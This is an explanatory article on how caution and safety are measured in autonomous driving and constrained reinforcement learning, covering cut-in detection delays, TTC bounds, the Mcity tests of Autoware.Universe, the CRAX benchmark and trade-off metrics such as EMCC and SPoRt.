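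The evidence on speed is more limited. In multi-lane traffic, MoE-RM-SRL averaged 7.34 metres per second with no collisions. With forced cut-ins, it averaged 6.69 metres per second, and 13.4% of runs ended in a collision. The paper gives no baseline speeds for those tests. For two-lane traffic, it plots average speed against the collision-free rate. The ordinary deep Q-network drives fast but becomes much less safe as traffic gets denser, while MoE-RM-SRL combines a high collision-free rate with competitive speed at every traffic density.

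Comparing MoE-RM-SRL with the methods that were equally safe is more informative. The two-lane test score combines speed with the distances to the cars ahead, and MoE-RM-SRL scored 217.9, against 214.0 for MP-RL and 213.1 for SR-RL. If all three kept equally safe distances, the difference amounts to 2% to 3% of the desired speed. These scores support the claim that MoE-RM-SRL loses no speed, but any gain over the best baselines in ordinary traffic is small.

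Average speed also doesn't measure how often the car braked hard, how close it came to other vehicles or how long it took to restore a safe distance. A collision ends the episode, so a reckless car's average covers only the period before it crashed. In the exit test, a car can keep up its speed and avoid every collision but still miss its exit, as MoE-RM-SRL did in about a fifth of runs.

The speeds were low for a highway. Yan and colleagues capped the car's speed at 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres per hour, and the surrounding traffic started at 5 to 6 metres per second. The required distances may also have been very short. The paper uses the same symbol for the reaction time in its safe-distance formula and for the simulator's step of 0.125 seconds. If the two values are the same, and both cars travel at 7.34 metres per second with equally good brakes, the car behind needs a gap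 of only 0.9 metres.

### When the car senses a cut-in late

A car can't restore its following distance until it detects that another car has cut in. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios*, calculated how a delay in detection affects adaptive cruise control (ACC), which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. During the delay, the ACC continues to follow the previous lead car and may accelerate toward it. In their model, the ACC brakes as hard as it can once it senses the new car.

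The delay in each calculation is fixed, at up to 0.3 seconds. The randomness comes from the ACC's settings, such as its desired time gap and how quickly the car carries out a command. Zhang and colleagues drew these from distributions fitted to data on commercial systems. A crash probability of 0.8 therefore means that 40 of the 50 sampled combinations of settings lead to a crash in the same situation, and each combination either always leads to a crash there or never does.

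The cut-in car started up to 5 metres closer than the ACC's desired gap and up to 5 metres per second slower than the follower, then braked for two seconds. Without a delay, no setting led to a crash. A delay of 0.3 seconds raised the crash probability to an average of 0.1 across all the cut-ins. The probability was 0.8 for the most aggressive cut-in, 0.02 when the cut-in car was 3 metres too close and 3 metres per second slower, and zero when the speed difference was below 2 metres per second.

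If the delay varied at random, the overall crash probability would be the average of the crash probabilities at each possible delay, weighted by how likely each delay is. For example, if the delay were zero in half of the most aggressive cut-ins and 0.3 seconds in the other half, the crash probability would be 0.4. The average delay would not be enough to calculate this, because the crash probability doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the delay.

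These probabilities likely understate the risk across all 334 settings that Zhang and colleagues examined, because the 50 settings in the crash calculations all came from the 208 that remained stable with a delay of 0.3 seconds. In a stable setting, a disturbance to the gap dies away instead of growing.

Predicting the cut-in can compensate for the delay. With 0.6 seconds of anticipation, the average crash probability fell from 0.1 to 0.01. The study does not account for false predictions, which would make the car slow down for cut-ins that never happen.

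### TTC limits under random motion

The safe-distance formula assumes that cars respond exactly to their brakes. In *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (September 2026), Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues allow for continual random disturbances to motion and calculate an upper limit on the probability of a collision. The paper doesn't cover highway driving or reinforcement learning, but a similar limit could apply to a learned driving policy.

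They set a critical time τ and define a danger score B = exp(τ − TTC), which rises to 1 as TTC falls to τ. At every moment, the controller must choose an action that keeps the expected rate of change of B at or below −αB + β, where α and β are constants. If it always can, and α is at least as large as β, the probability that TTC reaches the critical time within T seconds is at most

1 − (1 − γ)e^(−βT)

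where γ is the highest value that B can have at the start. With γ = 0.1 and β = 0.018, as in their first experiment, the limit is about 25% over 10 seconds but 69% over a minute. A probability of this kind means little without its time span.

The paper also adds a recovery rule in which the agent switches to a backup manoeuvre, such as emergency braking, when TTC falls to the critical time, and continues it until TTC is twice that. Using two thresholds keeps the agent from switching back and forth around one. If the manoeuvre succeeds at least 90% of the time, a 25% limit on the collision probability falls to 2.5%.

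Recovering TTC doesn't necessarily restore a safe distance. In the cut-in example, TTC starts at 4 seconds. If 4 seconds were the critical time, the backup manoeuvre would end at a TTC of 8 seconds, after 1.0 second of braking at 3 m/s² or 4.0 seconds at 1 m/s². The car braking at 1 m/s² would still be travelling at 26 metres per second, 8 metres behind the leader, which is about half the 16.2 metres that the safe-distance formula requires.

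Barthel Sorensen and colleagues tested their controller without the backup manoeuvre on two agents whose paths cross. They designed the controller on the assumption that the other agent will steer toward a collision as fast as it can, but in this test the other agent moved straight ahead. Over 1,000 trials with random disturbances, they compared the controller with three others based on different measures of danger.

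| Controller | Avoided collision | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| TTC-based | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| Collision cone | 97.6% | 6.0% |
| Velocity obstacle | 78.3% | 4.3% |
| Future-focused | 62.4% | 59.0% |

The collision-cone controller was the safest but rarely reached the goal. The future-focused controller collided in 37.6% of trials, although its settings implied a limit of 25%. Barthel Sorensen and colleagues conclude that this controller could not always find an action that met the condition on B, and the limit does not hold without one.

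## Grading a driving system's caution from outside: the Mcity tests

Regulators and independent testers usually can't inspect a company's driving software, so they have to measure its caution from how the car moves. Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan designed tests for this purpose. They released a preprint in May 2025 and a two-part paper in October 2026. Part I sets out the method, and *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* applies it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, mostly in a simulation of the university's Mcity test track.

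Autoware.Universe is a modular system, not a policy learned by reinforcement learning. It has separate software for predicting how other vehicles will move and for planning the car's own path. The method would work equally well on a learned policy because the testers never look at how the system chooses its actions. They only control the other road users and record positions, speeds and collisions.

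The framework has two parts. The Behavioral Competency Test puts the car in 14 set situations, such as a cut-in or a pedestrian crossing, and the Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate over whole laps in simulated traffic.

### Cases drawn from human driving

For the cut-in test, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic. Each case sets the gap between the cars and their difference in speed when the other car starts to move sideways. The testers then calculated the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision and compared it with how hard human drivers brake in cut-ins.

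Low-risk cases need braking of 0.27 to 1.96 m/s², medium-risk cases up to 4.41 and high-risk cases up to 7.06. Only about 10% of the human braking was harder than 1.96 m/s², and about 1% was harder than 4.41. The testers left out easier cases, which need almost no braking, and harder ones, in which no car could avoid a crash. They sampled high-risk cases most densely. The cut-in test has 36 cases, and all 14 tests together have 783.

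Each case runs three times because the outcome can vary. In one case, another vehicle turned right across the car's path. The car crashed without braking in one run, but braked and narrowly avoided a collision in the other two. The starting TTC differed by at most 0.03 seconds between runs. A collision in any run fails the case, and one failed case fails the competency. Three runs may still be too few for a policy that draws its actions at random, since a policy that crashed in 10% of its runs on a case would pass that case 73% of the time.

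A pass is supposed to certify the competency at 95% confidence. According to Part I, this assumes that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and the cut-in calculation sets the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The 95% therefore measures how thoroughly the cases cover the possible settings, not how rarely the car crashes. The right-turn example shows that nearly identical cases can end differently.

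### Five grades for a cut-in

Part I counts both too little and too much margin as faults. Near misses make other road users nervous, while unexpectedly hard or early braking slows traffic and can cause a rear-end crash. So runs without a collision receive one of five grades, from aggressive to ultra-conservative. The cut-in test uses three measures.

| Grade | Normalised minimum TTC | Minimum gap ratio | Speed recovery time |
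|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.5 or more | Below 0.2 | Below 4 s |
| Assertive | 1 to 1.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 4 to 8 s |
| Normal | 0 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 8 to 16 s |
| Conservative | −0.5 to 0 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 16 to 30 s |
| Ultra-conservative | Below −0.5 | 0.8 or more | 30 s or more |

Normalised minimum TTC compares the car with two imaginary drivers in the same situation. One brakes at once and reaches a minimum TTC of T₀. The other brakes after 1.5 seconds, a typical delay for a surprised human, and reaches T₁.₅. The score is

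ln(T₀/TTC_min) / ln(T₀/T₁.₅)

Suppose T₀ is 2 seconds and T₁.₅ is 1 second. A car with a minimum TTC of 1.4 seconds scores about 0.5, which is normal. A minimum of 0.7 seconds scores 1.5, which is aggressive, and a minimum of 3 seconds scores −0.6, which is ultra-conservative. The comparison adjusts for difficulty because a TTC of 1 second may be careless in an easy cut-in but unavoidable in a hard one.

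The adjustment can break down in the cut-in test, where the imaginary drivers aim for a clearance of zero instead of the 4 metres used in most other tests. If a driver brakes evenly until the gap and the closing speed reach zero together, TTC also falls to zero and the formula no longer works. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they avoided this, so the cut-in scores deserve some caution.

The minimum gap ratio is the smallest gap during the manoeuvre divided by the gap at the start. If the gap starts at 10 metres and shrinks to 6, the ratio is 0.6.

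Speed recovery time runs from the end of the other car's lane change until the tested car regains 90% of its earlier speed. A short time means the car barely braked, and a long one means it braked more than necessary. A longer speed recovery time therefore indicates more caution, whereas a longer time to restore a safe distance indicates less. The normal range comes from studies in which human drivers took about 8 to 16 seconds to return to normal following after a cut-in, a related but different event.

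Autoware.Universe passed the test with no collisions in 108 runs. The last column below combines normalised TTC and gap ratio into one grade for the period before the conflict ends.

| Grade | Normalised minimum TTC | Minimum gap ratio | Speed recovery time | Combined grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Assertive | 1 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Normal | 6 | 36 | 108 | 2 |
| Conservative | 1 | 34 | 0 | 3 |
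| Ultra-conservative | 98 | 20 | 0 | 85 |

The paper reports 91% of runs as ultra-conservative in its appendix but 79% in its summary table. The appendix figure counts the 98 runs graded ultra-conservative on TTC alone, and the table figure counts the 85 runs whose combined grade was ultra-conservative. An aggressive or assertive gap ratio overrides a milder TTC grade, which removed at least 14 runs from the ultra-conservative group. At least one other run moved into the group.

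Liu and colleagues write that the worst-performing measure determines a run's grade, starting with aggressive. The published counts fit a rule that gives each run the first grade either measure received, in the order aggressive, assertive, ultra-conservative, conservative, normal. They don't fit a rule that always takes the more aggressive of the two grades, which would allow at most 20 ultra-conservative runs overall. Under the rule that fits, a run with one normal and one ultra-conservative measure counts as ultra-conservative, which makes the car look more cautious than its gap ratios alone would suggest.

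The gap ratio also does not give the actual distance between the cars. In 82 runs the gap was under 2 metres at the start, so even a conservative ratio of 0.7 would leave less than 1.4 metres. At the car's normal speed in this test, 8.3 metres per second, the safe-distance formula with a 0.3-second delay would require 2.5 metres behind an equally fast car.

The median speed recovery time was 14.8 seconds, and all the times were between 13.9 and 15.3 seconds, within the normal range. The same runs can therefore look extremely cautious on one measure and normal on another.

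Reaction time, the delay between the start of the cut-in and the start of braking, doesn't affect the grade. Anything under 0.7 seconds counts as fast, and 1.5 seconds or more counts as slow. The car's reaction time was zero in 98 runs and at most 0.1 seconds in the rest, so it may have been braking before the cut-in began.

That might explain why the cases were easier than their risk levels suggest. At least 43 runs were high-risk, meaning the car should have had to brake harder than 4.41 m/s² to avoid a crash. It never crashed, and its average braking was no more than 2.07 m/s² in any run. Liu and colleagues calculated that only two of the actual runs required braking harder than 2 m/s².

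### Post-encroachment time at a crosswalk

While TTC measures danger as two road users approach each other, post-encroachment time (PET) measures how narrowly they missed. It is the time between the first road user leaving the conflict zone (the patch of road where their paths cross) and the second entering it. If a pedestrian leaves the conflict zone 6.0 seconds into a run and the car enters it at 7.2 seconds, PET is 1.2 seconds. A negative value means the car went first.

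A PET below 1 second is aggressive, 1 to 1.5 is assertive, 1.5 to 2 is normal, 2 to 5 is conservative, and 5 or more is ultra-conservative. In 150 runs of the crosswalk test, the car approached at 5 metres per second while a pedestrian crossed, and it never hit the pedestrian.

| PET grade | Runs |
|---|---|
| Aggressive (0.6 to 0.9 s) | 6 |
| Assertive | 1 |
| Normal | 3 |
| Conservative | 41 |
| Ultra-conservative | 62 |
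| Car had not entered the conflict zone when the test ended | 37 |

The 37 runs in the last group have no measured PET because a test ends once a collision is no longer possible. These runs are censored, like an unfinished recovery. The appendix counts them all as ultra-conservative, but the summary table appears to count them as normal, since it lists 24.67% of runs as normal after the crossing, which is 37 of 150. Of the measured PETs, 91% are conservative or ultra-conservative.

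The same problem affects the test with a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane. The summary table lists a third of those runs as normal, the same share in which the car drove past without stopping, sometimes with only 24 centimetres to spare.

In 41 crosswalk runs, 35 of them high-risk, the car braked too gently to stop 0.75 metres short of the pedestrian's path. It braked harder than necessary in nine runs, all low-risk. In the most demanding run, it needed a deceleration of 2.02 m/s² but averaged 1.63, and the pedestrian left the conflict zone 0.6 seconds before the car entered it.

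### Conservative in one test, crashing in another

Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14 competencies. The grades below cover the period until the conflict ends, the cruising phase for following, and the whole run for the stopped vehicle and the traffic light.

| Situation | Result | Runs with a collision | Most common grade, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in | Pass | 0% | Ultra-conservative, 79% |
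| Following a car | Pass | 0% | Ultra-conservative, 100% |
| Car drifts in from the next lane | Pass | 0% | Aggressive, 51% |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | Pass | 0% | Normal, 61% |
| Stopped vehicle partly in the lane | Pass | 0% | Ultra-conservative, 65% |
| Traffic light | Pass | 0% | Normal, 100% |
| Turning left across traffic | Fail | 2.6% | Ultra-conservative, 66% |
| Another car turns right | Fail | 2.8% | Aggressive, 46% |
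| Joining a roundabout | Fail | 6.7% | Ultra-conservative, 48% |
| Turning right | Fail | 32.4% | Ultra-conservative, 25% |
| Another car joins a roundabout | Fail | 45.9% | Aggressive, 53% |
| Another car turns left | Fail | 55.6% | Ultra-conservative, 36% |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | Fail | 71.2% | Aggressive, 16% |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | Fail | 78.8% | Aggressive, 21% |

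The car's results differed most sharply between the two pedestrian tests. At a crosswalk, the car started braking within 1.5 seconds and never hit anyone. Away from a crosswalk, it approached at the same speed but hit the pedestrian in 78 of 99 runs. In 15 of the other 21 runs, it avoided a collision only because it reached the crossing point first. The high grade at the crosswalk did not predict this result, which suggests that caution is not a single trait the car carries from one situation to the next.

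The detailed results suggest that when another car turned left across the tested car's path, the outcome depended on whether the tested car was already slowing down. It was slowing down in all 132 runs without a collision, and 131 of those were graded ultra-conservative on normalised TTC. In 102 of the 165 collisions, it continued at full speed and then braked about two seconds late or not at all. In the other 63, the two cars were already too close when the turn began. The grades cover only runs without a collision, so on their own they would make a system that crashed in more than half of these runs look extremely cautious.

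The car also braked about equally hard no matter how much braking the situation required. In the cut-in test, it averaged between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s² of braking in every run, while the required braking ranged from 0.11 to 4.88 m/s². The same response looks overcautious in an easy case and inadequate in a hard one, so the grade depends partly on which cases the tester chose.

Some failures had more to do with competence than with caution. When an oncoming car drifted into its lane, Autoware.Universe did not steer away in any of 153 runs. Braking can also cause a crash. In two low-risk roundabout cases, the automated car passed the merging point first and slowed almost to a stop just beyond it, and the other vehicle hit it from behind in all six runs.

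The car stopped at least 7.4 metres behind a braking lead vehicle in every run, and usually 6 to 8 metres from a partly parked vehicle. It may reasonably be called cautious toward obstacles directly ahead, but not toward road users who cross its path. An evaluator should therefore report caution separately for each type of hazard, alongside the collision rate.

The individual results are also less stable than the total. The May 2025 preprint reported 6 passes out of 14 as well, but two of the six were different. Between the two versions, the cut-in and same-direction drift tests changed from fail to pass, while turning left and joining a roundabout changed from pass to fail. The test cases changed too, with the left-turn test growing from 53 cases to 91. Because one collision fails a competency, adding cases makes it harder to pass.

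A small difference in collision rate can also decide the result. The car completed 108 cut-in runs without a crash, but by the bound for zero observed crashes, its true collision rate on those cases could be as high as 2.7%. It failed the left-turn test with a collision rate of 2.6%.

### Estimating a crash rate from rare crashes

The Driving Intelligence Test uses laps of the Mcity route to estimate how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic. The competency tests can't provide this rate, because the testers chose the cases for their difficulty. Dangerous moments are so rare in realistic traffic that most laps would include none, so the testers make them more common and then correct the estimated crash rate for the increase, a technique called importance sampling.

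Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one lap in 10,000, and the tester raises that to one in 10. Each resulting crash counts as 0.001 of a crash, because the cut-in was 1,000 times more common than normal. A test of 3,500 laps would include about 350 cut-ins. If the car crashed in half of them, the weighted total would be 175 × 0.001 = 0.175 crashes, or one for every 20,000 laps. That is the correct rate, although 3,500 ordinary laps would probably have included no dangerous cut-ins.

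In general, if lap i has traffic xᵢ, and P and q are the probabilities of that traffic under natural and altered conditions, the estimate over n laps is

crash rate per lap ≈ (1/n) Σ [P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × (1 if the car crashed, 0 if not)

Cao and colleagues used the same kind of correction to convert results from their deliberately aggressive highway traffic into a crash rate for natural driving.

The weight P/q is a product of many ratios, one for each action of each vehicle. If the tester altered every vehicle, a few laps with enormous weights could dominate the result. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes how to avoid this by altering only the critical variables and leaving everything else natural, so that the remaining ratios equal 1.

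Liu and colleagues do this by altering one vehicle at a time. For each nearby vehicle, they multiply the natural probability of each possible move by the chance that it would cause a crash, and add the products. They then alter the vehicle with the highest total. They estimate the chance of a crash from a model of human driving, so they need no knowledge of the system under test. Different moves might be dangerous for an unusual learned policy. The weights would still correct for the altered traffic if every dangerous move remained possible, but the estimate could take many more laps to settle.

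Liu and colleagues ran about 3,500 laps over roughly 936 hours and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one every 332 miles. They put the rate for human drivers in Michigan at one crash every 333,000 miles, which is about 1,000 times lower. The true ratio may be somewhat smaller, because the human figure comes from crash records, which probably miss many minor bumps, while the simulation includes impacts below 5 miles per hour.

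The estimate also depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan data. According to the preprint, the researchers had used those same data to set how often simulated drivers make mistakes, so the close match is weaker evidence of realism than it would otherwise be.

The crash rate is a poor measure of freezing because the preprint excludes laps on which the car got stuck. On one such lap, another vehicle's slight encroachment in a small roundabout triggered a software error that left the car unable to continue. The developers fixed the error after the researchers reported it. On another lap, the car stopped at a green light because it predicted that another vehicle would run a red light.

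### Limits of the tests

The simulation gave Autoware.Universe the exact positions of other road users instead of sensor data, so the results don't cover crashes caused by a failure to detect something. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that simulated drivers may not behave like real ones over long periods, and that they tested compliance with traffic law only at a traffic light. The 14 situations match crash types that account for 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county.

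A small trial on the real track showed that the method works on a commercial car without access to its software. The researchers tested a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving on five cases with a left-turning vehicle and five with a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, using dummies on low robotic platforms. The car passed all ten, but ten passes are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%.

The study did not cover effects on traffic flow, which matter when weighing the drawbacks of caution. Liu and colleagues note that Cruise's driverless cars reportedly blocked intersections in San Francisco. Autoware.Universe followed other cars at a median headway of 8.5 seconds, and anything above 3 seconds is ultra-conservative. At 8.3 metres per second, a lane full of 5-metre cars spaced that way would carry about 400 cars an hour, compared with about 1,300 at a headway of 2.2 seconds, the upper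 end of the normal range.

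## Simulated robots under a safety budget

The Mcity tests measure the caution of a finished system. Researchers who train simulated robots often set the level of caution beforehand, as a budget for unsafe behaviour, and then compare the reward achieved with different training methods within that budget. Repeating the comparison with several budgets gives a trade-off curve.

### Reward under a cost budget

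The formal version of this problem is a constrained Markov decision process. It adds a safety cost c(s, a), which the simulator charges for each unsafe step, and a budget d. The best policy is the one that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where E is the average over random runs, r is the reward and γ is the discount. If every unsafe step costs 1, a budget of 25 allows 25 unsafe steps per episode on average, ignoring the discount. Evaluators usually ignore it too and report plain totals.

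Under a safety budget, the designer chooses how much unsafe behaviour to accept, and training sets how heavily that behaviour counts against reward. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess how many points of reward to deduct for a crash, as they would with a crash penalty.

### A price that rises while the robot overspends

The Lagrangian method does this by putting a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost. Let J_R be the policy's expected total reward and J_C its expected total cost. The method works with the combined score

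J_R − λ(J_C − d)

and repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost per episode, J_C.
2. Change the price to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a small step size. The price rises while the robot is over budget and falls while it is under.
3. Improve the policy on reward minus λ times cost.

Schmidt and colleagues' method automatically weights risk at junctions, following the same principle. Suppose a robot has a safety budget of 25 and a choice of three routes.

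| Route | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through the hazards | 36 | 100 |
| Around most of them | 34 | 25 |
| Wide detour | 20 | 5 |

The penalty weight starts at zero, so the robot takes the straight route and exceeds the safety budget by 75. With η = 0.001, the weight rises to 0.075. The straight route's penalized return is now 36 − 7.5 = 28.5 and the middle route's is about 32.1, so the robot switches to the middle route. That route uses exactly the budget of 25, so the weight stops changing.

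With a step size of η = 0.01, the first update raises the penalty weight to 0.75, and the robot takes the wide detour. Its cost is then 20 under budget, so the penalty weight falls to 0.55 and the robot moves to the middle route. A large step size can thus make a policy too cautious for a while. Real policies change gradually, so the penalty weight may keep rising for some time before the cost falls.

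The penalty per unit of cost is related to the slope of the trade-off curve. Moving from the detour to the middle route adds 0.7 points of reward for each extra unit of cost, while moving from the middle route to the straight one adds less than 0.03. Any penalty between those two rates keeps the robot on the middle route.

### The Goal task and the CRAX benchmark

Safety Gymnasium is a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks with safety costs. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) rebuilt some of these tasks, made most of them harder and added new ones. Their simulator runs on a graphics processor and reaches 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety Gymnasium, so they could train every method with ten random seeds.

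In the Goal task, a small rolling robot moves through a walled arena, sensing its surroundings with simulated lidar. It earns reward for approaching a goal and a bonus for reaching it, after which the goal reappears somewhere else. The easiest level has 12 hazard zones that the robot can drive through. At distance x from the centre of a zone with radius R, the cost per step is proportional to max(0, 1 − x/R), so it is zero at the edge and highest in the centre. Harder levels add solid obstacles, and the robot incurs a cost when it touches one. In one episode on the easiest level, a policy that ignored cost drove through hazards and reached 33 goals, while one trained under a safety budget went around most hazards and reached 31.

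CRAX has eight tasks, each with three levels, and five types of constraint:

- **Hazards:** the robot touches an obstacle or enters a hazard zone.
- **Speed:** it exceeds a speed limit.
- **Height:** it rises above a limit, as if under a low ceiling.
- **Contact:** a foot that should stay in the air touches the ground.
- **Boundary:** it leaves the permitted area.

Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe methods with ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. Each trained for 500 million steps with a cost budget of 25. A method counts as safe on a task if its average cost is below 25, and the safe method with the highest reward wins.

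| Method | Treatment of cost | Wins out of 24 | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from reward at a fixed price | 1 | 50% |
| PPOLag | Adjusts the price by the Lagrangian method | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | Also adjusts the price to the size and trend of the overspending | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Increases a penalty while the policy is over budget | 8 | 71% |
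| FOCOPS | Limits how far each update can change the policy | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and reducing cost | 3 | 58% |

No method is best on every task. PPOLag stays within the budget most reliably but often earns little reward. PPO did best on two tasks, but it stayed within the budget on both without being trained to, so the budget did not constrain it.

The cut-off at 25 also gives tiny differences in cost too much weight. On the easiest Goal level, five methods had average costs between 24.8 and 25.2. FOCOPS had the highest reward, 37.2, but counted as unsafe because its cost was 25.1, so PPOLag ranked first with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. The Lagrangian method pushes a policy's cost toward the budget, so the final cost can fall just above or below it by chance.

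A robot can also count as safe without doing its job. On the hardest Lift level, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping four feet off the ground. PPO earned a reward of 15.6 at a cost of 135.9, while every method that kept to the budget earned 0.1 or less. P3O earned 0.1 and the others that kept to the budget earned 0.0, which counts as one of P3O's eight wins. These robots may have fallen over early, which ends the episode before much cost can build up.

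Poor training can exaggerate the reward lost to safety. When the robot had to push a block to a goal on the easiest level, PPO earned a reward of 64.5 at a cost of 227.7, PPOLag earned 26.6 at a cost of 17.6, and FOCOPS earned 64.3 at a cost of 24.4. PPOLag earned less than half of PPO's reward, while FOCOPS earned almost all of it at about a ninth of the cost. In a separate set of runs, Tomilin and colleagues varied a single setting that limits the size of policy updates. PPOLag earned 25.3 with the setting at 0.3 and 81.2 with it at 0.1, and its cost was near 25 both times. Most of PPOLag's lost reward therefore came from the training settings, and a trade-off curve drawn through PPO and the first PPOLag policy would have greatly overstated the loss due to safety.

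Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPOLag with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to all three. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it, as in the three-route example. An average slope over the whole curve would therefore understate the reward lost by tightening an already strict budget.

Final results leave out what happens during training. On a task that limits a humanoid robot's speed, P3O finished with a cost of 19.3, well within the budget, but its average cost over training was more than double the budget.

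### What a total cost hides

The budget limits the average cost over episodes, so individual episodes can exceed it. In the three-route example, a robot with a budget of 50 could go straight through the hazards in a third of its episodes, at a cost of 100 each, and take the middle route in the rest. Its average cost would be exactly 50.

A total can also hide the pattern within an episode. Suppose two robots record these costs over 12 steps.

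| Robot | Cost at each step | Total | Longest run of unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 4 | 4 |

Robot A enters danger four times and leaves after one step each time. Robot B enters once and stays for four steps. Expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), a measure from 2024, distinguishes them. The evaluator finds the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost in each episode and averages these lengths over episodes. If these were two episodes of the same policy, its EMCC would be (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5.

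The longest run is the longest recovery time in the episode, in steps, so a low EMCC means that the policy gets out of danger quickly. As with other recovery times, the weakness is that a single safe step resets the count. The sequence 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 has a longest run of only 4, even though the robot spends eight of nine steps in danger.

EMCC also doesn't measure how severe each violation is. In the Goal task, ten steps near the edge of a hazard zone, at a cost of 0.1 each, have the same total cost as one step at the centre, at a cost of 1. The ten mild steps would score ten times worse on EMCC. Two policies at the same point on a trade-off curve can therefore differ in how long, how often and how severely they break the rules, and an evaluator needs the individual costs to tell them apart.

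### Cost removed per percentage of reward lost

A single number for the trade-off makes methods easy to rank. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026), it is the trade-off ratio:

ρ = percentage of cost removed / percentage of reward lost

Both percentages are relative to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that ignores cost. A policy that removes 60% of the cost and loses 30% of the reward has a ratio of 2.

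Papadopoulos and Vouros used the ratio to evaluate SafeQIL on four Safety Gymnasium tasks with three training seeds. SafeQIL has to learn safe behaviour without observing a cost. It receives the task reward and 40 recordings of a person completing the task without violations. It learns to recognise states that resemble those in the recordings and lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar states.

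| Task | SAC: reward, cost | SafeQIL: reward, cost | Cost removed | Reward lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 27.47, 49.15 | 5.27, 34.22 | 30.4% | 80.8% | 0.38 |
| Circle | 58.81, 392.20 | 27.06, 29.28 | 92.5% | 54.0% | 1.71 |
| Button | 19.49, 299.27 | −3.81, 70.11 | 76.6% | 119.5% | 0.64 |
| Push | 1.50, 245.36 | −0.62, 57.20 | 76.7% | 141.3% | 0.54 |

On Goal, SafeQIL had the best ratio of the methods compared. On Circle, VICRL, which infers the hidden constraints from the recordings, did slightly better than SafeQIL, at 1.78. On Button and Push, the imitation method SAC-GAIL scored 0.68 and 1.30. Papadopoulos and Vouros prefer SafeQIL on Button because it scores 0.39 to SAC-GAIL's 0.34 on a second version of the ratio, which penalises variation between seeds. With three seeds, a difference that small is weak evidence. SafeQIL's cost on Button had a standard deviation of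 73, larger than the average cost.

A robot can get a high ratio by doing nothing. A parked robot that nothing runs into removes 100% of the cost and loses 100% of the reward, so its ratio is 1.0, higher than SafeQIL's on three of the four tasks.

The ratio can also penalise a policy that is better on both reward and cost. On Push, the human demonstrator earned a reward of 7.46 with no cost, while SAC earned 1.50. The demonstrator's "reward lost" is therefore −397%, and its ratio is −0.25, lower than that of any learned policy in the main comparison.

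The ratio also doesn't show how much cost remains. Suppose an evaluator tosses a coin before each episode to decide whether to run SAC or SafeQIL. This mixture removes half as much cost as SafeQIL and loses half as much reward, so it has the same ratio. A policy that removes 5% of the cost and loses 1% of the reward has a ratio of 5, although nearly all of the violations remain. Evaluators should report the percentage of cost removed and the percentage of reward lost separately, along with the actual reward and cost.

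### Limiting how far a policy departs from a safe one

A limit on average cost does not limit the probability that a given run goes wrong. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, put an upper limit on that probability by starting from a base policy that is already known to be fairly safe. They then allow a faster task policy to differ from it only up to a ratio α:

π_task(a|s) / π_base(a|s) ≤ α for every action a and state s

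If the base policy chooses a dangerous action with probability 0.02 and α is 1.12, the task policy may choose it with probability 0.0224 at most. (For continuous actions such as steering, the rule applies to probability densities.)

Over an episode of T steps, these small increases multiply. Any particular sequence of actions and states is at most α^T times as likely under the task policy, and this includes every sequence that ends in a violation. If the base policy's probability of a violation is at most ε, the task policy's is therefore at most

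ε × α^T

The guarantee requires no model of the environment, but it weakens quickly as episodes get longer. For a base violation probability of 0.9% and a limit of 10%, α can be 1.12 in a 21-step episode but only about 1.02 in a 100-step episode.

Cloete and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard. Being late also counted as a violation, so the robot could not avoid violations by standing still. The 0.9% figure came from about 10,000 runs of the base policy, with very high statistical confidence. They then trained task policies to reach the goal faster under different values of α and tested each in 1,000 runs.

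| α | Guaranteed limit on violations | Limit calculated from test runs | Average length of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | About 2.5% | 14.0 steps |
| 1.12 | 10% | About 2.5% | 13.7 steps |
| 100 | None | About 2.5% | 12.0 steps |

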